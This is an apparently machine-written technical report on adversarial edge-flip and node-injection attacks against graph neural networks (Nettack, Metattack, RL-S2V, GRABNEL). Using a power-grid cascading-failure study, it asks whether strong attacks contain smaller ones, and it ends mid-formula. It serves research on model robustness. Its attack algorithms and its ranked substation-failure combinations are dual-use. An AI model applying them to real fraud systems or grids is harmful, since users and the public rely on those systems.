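# Multi-step adversarial attacks on graph neural networks, and whether strong attacks build on smaller ones

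## Graph neural networks and attacks on their edges

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine learning model for data that form a network, such as papers linked by citations, accounts linked by payments, or atoms linked by chemical bonds. It classifies each item using both the item's own properties and those of its neighbours. Using the neighbours usually makes the classification more accurate, but it also means that an adversary who adds or removes a few links can change an item's classification without altering the item's own data.

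Most attacks of this kind choose their changes one at a time, keeping the most damaging link change before looking for the next. This shortcut still finds the strongest attack if the strongest attack with five changes contains the strongest with four, and so on down. Researchers adapted the question of whether attacks on GNNs have this property from a 2013 study of power grids, and it can be interpreted in more than one way.

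### The graph convolutional network

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. Its adjacency matrix A is a table of zeros and ones, with a 1 in row u and column v if an edge joins u and v. A node's degree is the number of its edges. Each node also has a list of numbers called its features. In Cora, a standard test dataset, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers and the edges are citations. Each paper has 1,433 features, which record the words in it, and belongs to one of seven subject classes. Node classification is the task of predicting the classes of all the nodes from the known classes of a few.

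Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the model that most attacks aim at, the graph convolutional network (GCN). They trained it on Cora with 20 labelled papers per class, 140 in all. One layer of a GCN computes a new vector for each node u as follows. It takes the vectors of u's neighbours and of u itself, multiplies the vector of each such node v by 1/√(d_u d_v), and adds up the results. Here d is a node's degree plus one, since every node counts as its own neighbour. The layer then multiplies the sum by a matrix W of learned weights, the same for all nodes, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero:

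h_u′ = σ( W · Σ_v h_v / √(d_u d_v) ), with the sum running over u and its neighbours.

Because of the factor 1/√(d_u d_v), a link added by an attacker carries more weight if the new neighbour has few other links. Suppose the target has three neighbours, so that d_u = 4. The new link raises d_u to 5, which slightly reduces the weight of every old neighbour. If the new neighbour had one link before, its d_v is now 3 and its weight is 1/√15, or about 0.26. If it had 99 links, its d_v is now 101 and its weight is about 0.04. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, proved a general version for a one-layer GCN under simplifying assumptions. They showed that nodes of low degree are easier to attack, and that they also do more harm as new neighbours if all the new neighbours carry equally misleading information.

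A second layer repeats the computation on the output of the first. Each neighbour's vector already includes information from its own neighbours, so the result at u depends on nodes two hops away. Bahi (2026) explains in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that a network with L layers draws on exactly the nodes within L hops. Kipf and Welling used two layers, and most attack papers do the same. After the last layer, the softmax function turns each node's scores into class probabilities.

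Averaging over neighbours helps because linked nodes tend to belong to the same class, a property called homophily. For example, a paper on neural networks mostly cites other papers on neural networks. An attacker who links it to papers on other topics breaks the pattern for that paper, and the GCN averages over the false neighbours as well as the real ones.

### What the attacker changes, knows and wants

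An edge flip adds an absent edge or removes an existing one. Nettack, the first attack on GNNs for node classification, mainly flips edges but also changes node features. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) introduced it in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*. They called an attack direct if the attacker manipulates the target node itself, and an influencer attack if the attacker manipulates only other nodes. An influencer attack on a fixed two-layer GCN has to stay close to its target, because flipping an edge between two nodes that are both more than two hops from the target doesn't change the prediction.

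In node injection, the attacker adds fake nodes and links them to real ones instead of flipping edges among existing nodes. *JANUS* (2025) and *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) both study it, the latter on the grounds that an attacker needs permission to alter existing parts of a graph. That is a fair objection to the realism of edge flips, since opening a new account on a social network is easier than deleting a stranger's friendship. The work on whether strong attacks build on smaller ones still concerns flips, and Fang and colleagues only added links between the target and existing nodes.

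A targeted attack is meant to change the classification of one chosen node, called the target node. A global attack is meant to lower the model's accuracy over the whole graph. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced the first global attack that works by corrupting the training data.

Attacks also differ in their timing. An evasion attack changes the graph after training and leaves the model fixed, while a poisoning attack changes the graph on which the model trains. Zügner and colleagues regarded poisoning as more realistic for node classification, since the nodes to be classified are already in the graph during training and the model would normally be retrained if the graph changed. Poisoning is harder to plan, because judging a candidate change properly requires a new training run, but it can do more damage. In *Adversarial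 Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) compared seven attacks under common conditions and found that a single change by Nettack made models misclassify an average of 27.8% of target nodes in evasion and 32.5% in poisoning.

A white-box attacker knows the model and its learned weights, and a black-box attacker does not. Many settings fall between these, where the attacker has the graph and the training labels but not the model. The attacker can then train a surrogate model, attack it, and hope that the same changes work on the real one. Ngo and colleagues call this setting grey-box, while *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* counts attacks through a surrogate as black-box. Nettack's surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear function between its layers, which makes the effect of each flip quick to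 compute.

Researchers measure how close an attack is to succeeding by the margin, which is the model's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class. The model misclassifies the node when the margin falls below zero. The attack success rate is the share of target nodes that an attack causes the model to misclassify. Fang and colleagues use "classification margin" to mean the change in the predicted probability of the true class, which this report calls the probability drop. The margin and the probability drop can disagree, because the true class may lose a good deal of probability and the model may still classify the node correctly if no other class has gained enough.

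### Too many combinations to try

The attacker's problem in evasion has a compact form. Let f be the trained model, A the original adjacency matrix, A′ the altered one, X the features and Δ the attack budget, the largest number of flips allowed. The attacker wants to

maximise L_atk( f(A′, X) ) subject to Σ_{u<v} |A_uv − A′_uv| ≤ Δ.

The sum counts the flipped pairs. L_atk is the attacker's loss function, a number that grows with the damage. For a targeted attack it can simply be the margin with its sign reversed. In poisoning, f itself depends on A′, because the model trains on the altered graph, and so one optimisation problem sits inside another. (Budgets come in other forms too, such as a fraction of the edges.)

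The obvious method is to try every combination of flips. An attacker can choose Δ flips from n possible ones in C(n, Δ) = n!/(Δ!(n − Δ)!) ways. Attack papers generally use the largest connected part of Cora, which has 2,485 nodes. There, n is 2,484 for flips at one target node and about 3.09 million for flips anywhere in the graph.

| Flips | Combinations at one target node | Combinations in the whole graph |
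|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,484 | 3.1 million |
| 2 | 3.1 million | 4.8 trillion |
| 3 | 2.6 billion | 4.9 × 10^18 |
| 4 | 1.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| 5 | 785 trillion | 2.3 × 10^30 |

A computer that tested a million combinations a second would need 43 minutes to try every three-flip attack on one target, 18 days for four flips and 25 years for five. Attacks of this size are ordinary. Fang and colleagues attacked 1,000 targets and allowed as many added links as each target already had, which is about four on average in Cora.

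The best set of edge flips is hard to find because the damage from one flip depends on the others. The number of possible sets does not make the problem hard on its own. Picking the five largest numbers from a list of 2,484 also has 785 trillion candidate answers, but one pass through the list is enough. Attacks would be just as easy to find if each flip did a fixed amount of damage. Zügner and colleagues considered the exact problem intractable even for their simplified surrogate, so they used an approximation. *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2022), which gives each edge a cost and limits the total, classes the resulting problem as a form of the knapsack problem. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, which means that no known fast method solves every case.

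The attacker also cannot simply follow the gradient, as is usual in machine learning, because the gradient gives the effect of a very small change, and an edge can only be present or absent. *EvA* (2025) points out that gradients describe changes close to the current graph and can misjudge the effect of flipping an edge.

### A small example

A model simpler than a GCN shows how flips interact. Suppose a target node and its three neighbours each score +1 for the true class, and the model averages the four scores and keeps the true label as long as the average is above zero. The attacker links the target to new neighbours, each of which scores −1. After k additions the total is 4 − k and the number of nodes is 4 + k, so the average is

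(4 − k)/(4 + k).

It starts at 1 and falls to 0.6, 0.33, 0.14, 0 and −0.11. The fourth addition produces a tie, and the fifth changes the label.

The new neighbours are identical, but each lowers the average by less than the one before because it is averaged with more neighbours. The first lowers it by 0.40, the second by 0.27, and the fifth by only 0.11. The effect of a link therefore depends on which links are already in place, and the fifth link changes the label only because four others were added before it.

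In this example, the attacker's choice of new neighbours makes no difference, so any attack with five links contains a best attack with four. But in real graphs, candidate neighbours differ in their features, their degrees and their own neighbours, and in a network with a second layer, flipping an edge at one node can change what another node passes on.

### Sets of flips and sequences of flips

On a static graph, one without time stamps, the order in which an attacker changes links does not affect the result. The model's output depends on the final adjacency matrix, and adding links a, b and c produces the same matrix in any of the six possible orders. The sum over neighbours inside each layer also ignores order. In poisoning, the model trains once, after all the changes, so again only the final graph matters. Papers on the subject often speak of attack sequences, but the sequence is the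 order in which a search program found the changes. Fang and colleagues, for example, write the best two-link "sequence" against a node in braces, as a set.

Power grids, where the question came from, respond to one failure before the next occurs, whereas a static graph given to a trained GNN does not change on its own between edge flips. *The sequential attack against power grid networks* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2014) reports two links in a test grid that can cause an 80% loss of power when they fail one after the other, but cause a loss of less than 10% when they fail simultaneously.

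Timing does matter when each edge has a time, as in a record of payments. Jeon, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults*, attacked models for such graphs, in which each edge consists of two nodes and a time, and information can travel only along paths whose edge times never decrease. *LoReTTA* (2025) likewise stresses that the attacker has to time the changes precisely. The effect of a false payment can depend on its date, but that date is part of the change itself. Jeon and colleagues altered the record before training, so their attack too is a set of dated edges, and the order in which the attacker chose them has no effect on the result.

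### Three readings of "strong attacks build on smaller ones"

An attack on a static graph is a set of edge changes, so it builds on a smaller attack if it includes all of that attack's changes. The general claim that strong attacks build on smaller ones can still mean several things.

Strict nesting is the most demanding version. It holds if, for every k, a best attack of size k + 1 contains a best attack of size k, so that the best attacks form one chain. A greedy attack, which always adds the most damaging next flip, then finds the best attack of every size, ties aside. Strict nesting fails if the best attack at even one size drops an earlier flip.

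Partial nesting holds if most of the strongest attacks of size k + 1 (say, the top ten) contain at least one of the top ten attacks of size k. This is the natural reading of Fang and colleagues, who write that powerful attacks "usually" contain strong ones that are one link smaller. Partial nesting supports a search that keeps several good partial attacks instead of one. It can also hold by chance, so a count of overlaps means little without knowing how many top attacks were compared and how many candidate links there were. If the attacker has only 20 candidate links, a random pair has a 76% chance of containing at least one of the ten best single links. With 2,484 candidates, the chance is 0.8%.

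The remaining question is how much damage an attacker gives up by insisting on a chain. *Incremental Submodular Maximization* (Bienkowski, Blikstad and colleagues, 2026) studies this for optimisation problems in general, using the example of large infrastructure projects, which are built in stages and have to be useful long before they are complete. Let F(S) be the damage done by a set S, O_k the best set of size k, and S_1 ⊂ S_2 ⊂ S_3 … a chain that grows by one flip at a time. A chain is measured by its largest ratio F(O_k)/F(S_k) over all sizes k, and the price of incrementality is this measure for the best possible chain. A price of 1 means strict nesting. A price of 1.25 means that some chain achieves at least 80% of the best possible damage at every size, even if the best attacks have no flips in common.

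An invented example with three links, a, b and c, separates the readings. Alone, a does 5 units of damage, and b and c do 4 each. Together, a and b do 7, a and c do 7, and b and c do 8. Strict nesting fails because the best single link is a, but the best pair is b and c. Partial nesting holds for lists of two because each of the two strongest pairs contains one of the two strongest single links. The chain that starts with a and adds b matches the best attack at size one and comes close at size two, where the best pair does 8/7, or about 1.14, times as much damage.

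If the best set of flips lowers the margin 1.14 times as much as the best chain does, whether that difference is small depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose the margin starts at 1, the best five flips lower it to −0.11, and the best chain lowers it to 0.02. The chain achieves 88% of the largest possible reduction in the margin, but the node keeps its correct label because the margin is still positive.

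## Building an attack one change at a time

Nettack builds a chain of this kind greedily. For one target in Cora, a five-flip attack then takes about 12,400 evaluations (five rounds of up to 2,484 candidates) instead of the 785 trillion needed to try every combination. Most later attacks on GNNs keep the greedy search and differ in how they score the candidates.

### Nettack

The attacker first trains the surrogate model on the original graph. Because Zügner and colleagues left out the nonlinear function between the two layers, the two weight matrices merge into a single matrix W, and the class scores of all nodes become

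Â²XW, where Â_uv = 1/√(d_u d_v) if u and v are linked or are the same node, and 0 otherwise.

The product XW gives each node a score for every class from its own features alone, and Â² mixes these scores over two hops. The weight of node v in the final score of the target u is

[Â²]_uv = 1/√(d_u d_v) · Σ_k 1/d_k,

where the sum runs over the nodes k that are neighbours of both u and v, and each node again counts as its own neighbour. A flip changes these weights but not XW. The attacker can therefore work out the exact effect of each flip on the surrogate without running the whole model again. The loop has four steps:

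1. List the flips that involve a node under the attacker's control and pass two tests for unnoticeability.
2. Compute what the surrogate's margin for the target would be after each flip.
3. Make the flip that gives the lowest margin, unless a change to a node's features gives a lower one.
4. Start again from the new graph, until the budget runs out.

Nettack keeps the weights W fixed while it chooses changes, even in a poisoning attack, where the model will be retrained on the altered graph. The attacker therefore learns only after retraining whether the changes still work.

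The first test concerns degrees. In many real networks, the share of nodes with d links falls roughly as d^(−α). Nettack fits the exponent α to the original and the altered graph, once separately and once with a shared value, and computes

Λ = 2 × (log-likelihood with separate exponents − log-likelihood with a shared exponent).

Nettack's first test allows a flip only if the test statistic Λ stays below 0.004, whereas an ordinary significance test at the 5% level would tolerate values up to 3.84. The second test covers features, and allows the attacker to add a word to a paper only if it often appears in other papers alongside words the paper already contains. Without the tests, Nettack added words such as "david" to papers on neural networks.

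Zügner and colleagues tried the attack on two citation networks, Cora-ML and Citeseer, and on PolBlogs, a network of political blogs. They chose 40 correctly classified targets in each of five random splits of the data, and allowed d + 2 changes for a target with d links. They then retrained a GCN on the altered graph and counted the targets that it still classified correctly:

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
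|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Nettack on the target itself | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Gradient attack on the target itself | 3% | 7% | 41% |
| Random links to nodes of other classes | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Nettack through five nodes near the target | 67% | 62% | 86% |

The changes still worked after retraining and on other models. DeepWalk, a method that learns from the links alone, classified 82% of the Cora-ML targets correctly before the attack and 2% after it. The choice of links clearly matters, since random links did much less damage on the citation networks. But a budget of d + 2 lets the attacker give a target more false neighbours than real ones. With only 1% of the targets still classified correctly, a better search could hardly have done better, so these results are weak evidence that the greedy choices were the best available.

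### Scoring flips by their gradients

Nettack relies on a simple surrogate model to compute exact scores, but an attacker can use gradients with any differentiable model. The attacker treats each entry of the adjacency matrix as a continuous variable, so a single backward pass gives the slope of the loss for every pair of nodes. *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding* (2018) describes the basic version, which changes the pair with the largest absolute gradient in a GCN, updates the graph and repeats.

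Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, tested a similar method, GradArgmax, which adds or removes an edge depending on the sign of its gradient. They let the attacker delete one edge within two hops of each target, so they could also try every possible deletion for comparison. GradArgmax lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 81.0% to 71.3%, and the best possible deletions lowered it to 70.7%. GradArgmax did more than 90% of the possible damage on all three citation networks, but only 68% on a network of 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards. Gradients can therefore be a good guide to a single deletion, although this test did not cover additions or larger attacks.

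Most gradient attacks compute a new gradient after every flip, which takes time. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an Efficient and General Framework of Robust Training*, made several flips per gradient. They held the total number of flips fixed and varied the number of rounds from about 100 down to 5. The attack became faster but did less damage as more flips shared one gradient. One would expect this if each flip changes the value of the others, because the gradient is then out of date after the first flip.

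In *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) also made several flips per gradient in a global attack. They first narrowed the targets by removing nodes with many links or a large margin. When they attacked nodes individually, most needed only a few false links, so a global attacker gains by using the budget on those nodes.

### Gradients through training

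A poisoning attacker needs to know how a flip affects the model after it has trained on the altered graph. If the model learns by gradient descent with step size η, its weights θ change at each training step according to

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η ∇_θ L_train(θ_t, A).

Each step uses the adjacency matrix A, so the final weights θ_T depend on A too. The slope of the attacker's loss therefore has two parts:

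dL_atk/dA = ∂L_atk/∂A + (∂L_atk/∂θ_T)(dθ_T/dA).

Changing the graph affects the model's loss directly, with the weights held fixed, and also through the different weights the model would have learned. Zügner and Günnemann called the gradient that combines both effects the meta-gradient and built Metattack on it. In each round, Metattack trains a new surrogate model for 100 steps on the current graph, then traces the loss back through all 100 steps to score each pair of nodes. It reverses the sign of the score for pairs that are already linked, since those links can only be removed, and adds or removes the link between the allowed pair with the highest score. The attacker doesn't know the true labels of most nodes, so the strongest version uses the surrogate's predictions on the original graph instead.

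On Cora-ML, a budget of 5% of the edges allows 399 flips, with one training run for each. These flips raised the error rate of a GCN from 16.6% to 24.5%. A version that ignored the second part of the slope raised it only to 17.2%, so most of the damage depended on tracing the effect of the flips through training. About 71% of Metattack's changes were new links between nodes of different classes. A simple rule that used the true labels to add such links at random and remove links within classes raised the error rate only to 18.0%, so this pattern alone doesn't explain Metattack's strength.

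Zügner and Günnemann also applied a GCN with its original weights to a graph in which Metattack had changed 25% of the edges. The GCN's accuracy fell only from 85% to 83%. The same edge changes can therefore be a strong poisoning attack but a weak evasion attack. Even if the best poisoning attacks on a graph form a chain, the best evasion attacks may not.

The scoring rule also influences where the flips go. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024) reports that attacks based on meta-gradients spread their changes unevenly over the graph, while attacks that use ordinary gradients with projected gradient descent do not. A shared pattern among the flips in a greedy attack may therefore come from how the attack scores them, and does not necessarily show where the graph is weakest.

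### Learning to value later steps

The attacks so far rate a flip by its immediate effect. Dai and colleagues also proposed RL-S2V, which rates it by the expected result at the end of the attack. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which choices pay off later. The attacker makes m changes and receives a reward only after the last one: +1 if the model's answer is then wrong and −1 if it is still right. The value of making change a in graph s is

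Q(s, a) = max_{a′} Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the graph after the change and a′ is the next change. The value of the last change is the reward itself.

In the earlier example with three links, link a did the most damage alone, but b and c formed the best pair. If the reward is the damage and m is 2, starting with link a has a value of 7 and starting with b has a value of 8. A greedy attacker starts with a, while an attacker who knows the true Q values starts with b or c. With a budget of one, link a is the right choice, so the best first step depends on how many steps follow.

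RL-S2V uses a GNN to estimate Q. To keep the number of options small, it chooses the two ends of an edge one after the other. On the main part of Cora, it scores fewer than 5,000 nodes over two rounds in total, instead of 3.09 million pairs. After training on many examples, it can attack new examples without querying the model.

Dai and colleagues tested RL-S2V on a model trained to count the separate pieces of a random graph. For graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, RL-S2V lowered the accuracy of the most accurate version of the model from 97.9% to 49.5%, while GradArgmax lowered it to 75.5%. On Cora, with one deletion per target, accuracy was almost the same under RL-S2V (71.2%) and GradArgmax (71.3%). An attack with one deletion has no later steps, so the Cora test can't show whether looking ahead helps.

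Other attacks use reinforcement learning to make different kinds of changes. The survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) describes ReWatt, which rewires edges and did better than RL-S2V, and NIPA, which injects fake nodes. According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), NIPA first adds the fake nodes without links, then chooses their links and labels step by step.

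### Adding fake nodes in batches

An attacker who injects nodes has to choose their features as well as their links. In *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) alternated between the two. They improved the features by gradient steps while the links stayed fixed, then improved the links while the features stayed fixed. On a large graph this takes a lot of memory, because the attacker has to store a number for every possible link between an injected node and a target.

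SeqGIA attacks the target nodes in batches. It ranks them by vulnerability, which is higher for nodes with few links and an uncertain classification. It then takes the most vulnerable targets together with a batch of fake nodes, chooses the fake nodes' features and links, and keeps the best links of each fake node up to a limit. It moves to the next batch without revising these choices. If each batch contains a tenth of the targets and a tenth of the fake nodes, the table of possible links for a batch is a hundredth the size of the full table.

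To save memory, SeqGIA extends a smaller attack. Chen and colleagues used it for the gradient-based attacks on larger graphs and ran those attacks without batches on smaller graphs, so their results don't show how much less damage an attack does when its early batches are fixed.

The methods differ considerably in the work that each step takes. N is the number of nodes:

| Attack | How it scores a change | Work per step |
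|---|---|---|
| Nettack | Exact effect on the surrogate | Up to N candidates for each node the attacker controls, each with an update over the target's two-hop neighbourhood |
| Fast gradient attack, GradArgmax | Slope of the loss | One gradient, with about N² entries |
| Metattack | Slope of the loss after training | One training run and a gradient back through it, with about N² entries |
| RL-S2V | Learned estimate of the final result | Proportional to the number of nodes plus edges, after a separate training phase |
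| SeqGIA | Slope of the loss for links and features | Repeated gradients over the targets and fake nodes in one batch |

### Staged edits under a query limit

An attacker without access to a model's weights may have to learn from its outputs, and each query can cost money or raise the risk of detection. Wan, Kenlay and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation*, designed GRABNEL for this situation. It attacks models that classify whole graphs, such as molecules, using only the class probabilities they return.

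GRABNEL divides its queries evenly among stages, one for each flip it can make. In each stage, it tries graphs that differ from the current base graph by one flip. After each query, it updates a simple statistical model that predicts the damage from counts of local patterns in the graph and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. It uses both to choose the next flip to try. When the queries for the stage run out, the most damaging graph becomes the new base graph. The attack ends as soon as the attacked network gives a wrong answer.

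Staging makes the search much smaller. The protein graphs in one dataset have 39 nodes on average, which gives an attacker 741 pairs to flip. For a graph of this size, Wan and colleagues' main budget allows 45 flips and 1,800 queries, or 40 queries per stage, which is enough to test about 5% of the single flips. An attacker who proposes all 45 flips at once has about 10^72 combinations to choose from, and 1,800 queries cover practically none of them. Staged results are also easier to interpret. If two graphs differ by one flip, that flip accounts for the difference in damage, but an attacker who tests 45 flips together can't tell which of them helped.

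Wan and colleagues tested the value of staging by removing it. On the protein graphs, the version that proposed all edits at once succeeded more often at first, because it used the whole budget from the start. By the end it had done worse than the full method, both there and on a dataset of handwritten digits converted into graphs. They also ran a staged attack that chose its flips at random. Its results, beside those of an unstaged random attack, separate the benefit of staging from the benefit of the statistical model. The table gives the accuracy of two models after each attack, with the GCN here classifying whole graphs:

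| Model and dataset | No attack | Random, all at once | Random, staged | GRABNEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, film collaborations | 50.5% | 47.4% | 46.2% | 45.2% |
| GCN, proteins | 71.7% | 19.5% | 10.1% | 10.8% |
| GCN, scientific collaborations | 79.7% | 67.0% | 49.8% | 35.4% |
| Graph U-Net, film collaborations | 55.3% | 45.3% | 42.1% | 41.3% |
| Graph U-Net, proteins | 79.5% | 75.0% | 66.6% | 58.8% |

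Staging helped in every row, even with random choices. The statistical model improved the attack most on the scientific collaborations, the largest graphs in the table. But the main budget was large, allowing 45 flips on an average protein graph, which has only 73 edges. With a tenth of that budget, GRABNEL reduced the GCN's accuracy on proteins to 26.4%, compared with 32.1% for staged random choices.

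Staging helps here because it makes better use of a limited number of queries. A search over all combinations includes every attack that a staged search can find, so with unlimited queries it would do at least as well. Staging can help even if the best attack of each size shares no changes with the best attack of the next size, so these results don't show that the strongest attacks contain smaller strong attacks.

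### How a greedy choice goes wrong

A gradient can misjudge a whole flip even in a very simple model. Suppose a model averages the scores of a target and its neighbours, as in the earlier averaging example. The target scores 0 and its two neighbours score 2 and 1, so the average is 1. The attacker can remove the neighbour with score 2 or add one with score −0.5:

| Change | Drop predicted by the gradient | Actual drop |
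|---|---|---|
| Remove the neighbour with score 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Add a neighbour with score −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.375 |

The gradient ranks the two changes in the wrong order because it uses the original number of scores in the average for both, although the removal lowers that number and the addition raises it. In a real GCN, the weights also depend on the neighbours' degrees. Zügner and colleagues compared gradients with the actual effects of flips and found that some even had the wrong sign. On PolBlogs, 41% of targets were still classified correctly after their gradient attack, compared with 36% after adding random links to the other class.

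Exact scores remove this error, but they don't help an attacker who needs to undo an earlier choice. In the example with links a, b and c, a greedy attacker starts with a and adds b, for 7 units of damage. To reach the best pair, b and c, the attacker would have to remove a, which reduces the damage to 4, and then add c. An attacker who accepts only improvements would never remove a. Xu and colleagues' attack can't make such corrections because it never changes the same edge twice. GRABNEL can reverse an earlier flip, and Wan and colleagues saw it do so occasionally. Beam search reduces the problem by keeping several partial attacks, so b can be kept alongside a after the first round.

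The hardest case for a greedy attacker is a pair of changes that do damage only together. The nonlinear function in a GCN can create such a pair. Suppose a hidden unit outputs max(0, z), z is −1.5, and each of two new links would raise z by 1. Either link alone leaves the output at 0, but both together raise it to 0.5. If the unit supports a wrong class, neither link looks useful until the other is in place. Nettack's surrogate has no such threshold, so Nettack can't detect this kind of pair even with exact scores.

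In another example, an attacker places a fake node with neutral features between the target and a distant paper on another topic. Linking the fake node only to the distant paper has no effect on the target, because no path connects either of them to it. Linking the fake node only to the target has little effect, because its features are neutral. With both links, the distant paper is two hops from the target, so a two-layer GCN uses its features when classifying the target. If the rules allow it, however, the attacker can often do more damage by linking the target directly to the distant paper.

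Limited feedback can have the same effect as such a pair. In the averaging example with identical false neighbours, each link lowers the score, but the label changes only when the fifth is added. An attacker who sees only labels therefore has no basis for choosing among the first four. RL-S2V partly avoids this difficulty by learning from the outcomes of complete attacks on many examples.

### When the order of changes matters

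The order of flips on a static graph doesn't affect the model's final output, but it can affect which attacks a step-by-step search can reach. Metattack, for example, never leaves a node without links, so to move a node's only link, it has to add the new link before it removes the old one. Nettack checks the degree distribution after every flip, so it can miss an addition and a removal that together would barely change the distribution, if the first flip alone would exceed the limit.

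In a graph with dated edges, the dates affect the model's output. Suppose account P pays Q on Monday and Q pays R on Tuesday. A model that passes information forward in time can carry information about P to R. If the two payments swap dates, the model can't do this, although the same accounts are still linked. The attacks by Jeon and colleagues and in *LoReTTA* choose dates as well as links, which makes the search larger. With 365 possible dates, the 3.09 million node pairs in the main part of Cora would become 1.1 billion candidates. A greedy attack can still add dated edges one at a time.

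The order of the attacker's actions matters most if the system responds during the attack. For example, a payment company might retrain its fraud model every night and freeze suspicious accounts. A false payment on Monday could then change the model that screens Tuesday's payment, or lead the company to block the account before the attack is finished. Speed also matters. Dai and colleagues give the example that a user who adds or deletes many friends in a short period would look suspicious.

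## Strong attack combinations in power grids and other networks

The claim that strong attacks build on smaller ones comes from *Risk-Aware Vulnerability Analysis of Electric Grids from Attacker's Perspective* (2013), a study of power grids. Zhu, Yan and colleagues looked for the groups of substations whose failure would bring down most of a grid, and noticed that most of the strongest groups of three contained a strong group of two. Fang and colleagues later tested the same idea on a graph neural network.

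In the 2013 study, an attack is a set of substations that all fail at once. As with edge flips on a static graph, only the set matters, so the containment claim has the same form in both settings.

### How a failure spreads

Zhu and colleagues treated the grid as a graph with substations as nodes and transmission lines as links. When a substation fails, its power shifts to other routes and may overload the substations there, causing them to fail in turn (a cascading failure).

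The load L_i of substation i is half the total power on the lines that meet there. (Power that passes through a substation counts once on the way in and once on the way out.) Electricity spreads over many lines at once instead of taking the shortest path, so the simulation computes the power on each line from a linear approximation of the physics. The capacity of a substation is its load before the attack times a tolerance α:

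C_i = α · L_i(0).

With α = 1.2, a substation that normally carries 100 units fails if its load rises above 120. The simulation removes the attacker's targets, recalculates all the loads, removes every overloaded substation, and repeats until no overloaded substation remains. The damage is the percent of failure,

PoF = 1 − (substations still working after the attack) / (substations working before it).

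### All attacks on up to three substations

The IEEE 118-bus system is a standard test grid with 118 substations, which engineers call buses. Zhu and colleagues set the tolerance to 1.2 and simulated every possible attack on one, two or three of them, which makes 118 single nodes, 6,903 pairs and 266,916 triples. The strongest attacks on one, two and three nodes had a PoF of 40.7%, 49.2% and 58.5%. The table lists the ten strongest of each size, with the number of substations that each brings down, including the targets:

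| Rank | One node | Failures | Two nodes | Failures | Three nodes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 48 | 17, 38 | 58 | 17, 38, 94 | 69 |
| 2 | 23 | 45 | 70, 98 | 58 | 17, 38, 96 | 68 |
| 3 | 38 | 43 | 38, 69 | 56 | 38, 69, 94 | 68 |
| 4 | 65 | 41 | 38, 94 | 56 | 17, 38, 69 | 67 |
| 5 | 24 | 40 | 23, 98 | 55 | 30, 38, 94 | 67 |
| 6 | 19 | 36 | 38, 96 | 55 | 17, 38, 82 | 66 |
| 7 | 34 | 32 | 30, 38 | 54 | 30, 38, 69 | 66 |
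| 8 | 68 | 32 | 30, 65 | 54 | 30, 38, 96 | 66 |
| 9 | 30 | 30 | 70, 86 | 54 | 38, 69, 96 | 66 |
| 10 | 17 | 19 | 70, 89 | 54 | 70, 88, 98 | 65 |

The best attacks are not strictly nested. Node 70 is the best single target, bringing down 48 substations, but the best triple doesn't include it. This is easy to miss because the pairs {70, 98} and {17, 38} tie for first place, each bringing down 58 substations. The first pair contains node 70, and the second is part of the best triple. Node 17 ranks only tenth on its own, bringing down 19 substations.

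A greedy attacker picks node 70, then node 98, then node 88. Together these bring down 65 substations, while the best triple brings down 69. The greedy attacker therefore achieves 94% of the possible damage at size three and all of it at sizes one and two. No other chain has a smaller worst proportional shortfall, because every triple that includes node 70 brings down at most 65 substations, and a chain that starts with the second-best node, 23, is already proportionally further behind at size one (45 substations instead of 48). For attacks on up to three nodes, the price of incrementality on this grid is 69/65, or about 1.06.

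Partial nesting clearly holds. All ten of the strongest pairs contain at least one of the ten strongest single nodes, compared with 16% of all pairs. All ten of the strongest triples contain at least one of the ten strongest pairs, compared with 0.4% of all triples. Zhu and colleagues noted {70, 88} in the last triple as an exception because they compared only the first two nodes listed in each triple, but that triple also contains {70, 98}, which ties for the best pair.

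Nine of the ten triples include node 38, however, so they are not ten separate confirmations. Much of the overlap comes from one substation that combines well with several others. The test also covers only one grid, one tolerance and attacks on at most three nodes. Zhu and colleagues explained the result by suggesting only that adding another critical node to a strong combination will probably produce another strong combination, though not necessarily the strongest.

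### A search that keeps several combinations

Even this small grid has about 175 million groups of five substations, and Zhu and colleagues estimated that one part of the power-flow calculation would alone take 20 days for all of them. They used their observation about the triples to design a faster search for the best attack on M substations:

1. Simulate the failure of each of the N substations alone. Keep the R most damaging ones as the first combinations, and put the P most damaging ones on a list of candidates.
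2. Join every combination kept so far to every candidate, and simulate each new combination.
3. Keep the R most damaging new combinations, and return to step 2 until they have M nodes.

This is a beam search, and with R = 1 and every node on the candidate list it becomes a greedy search. It needs

P × R × (M − 1) + N

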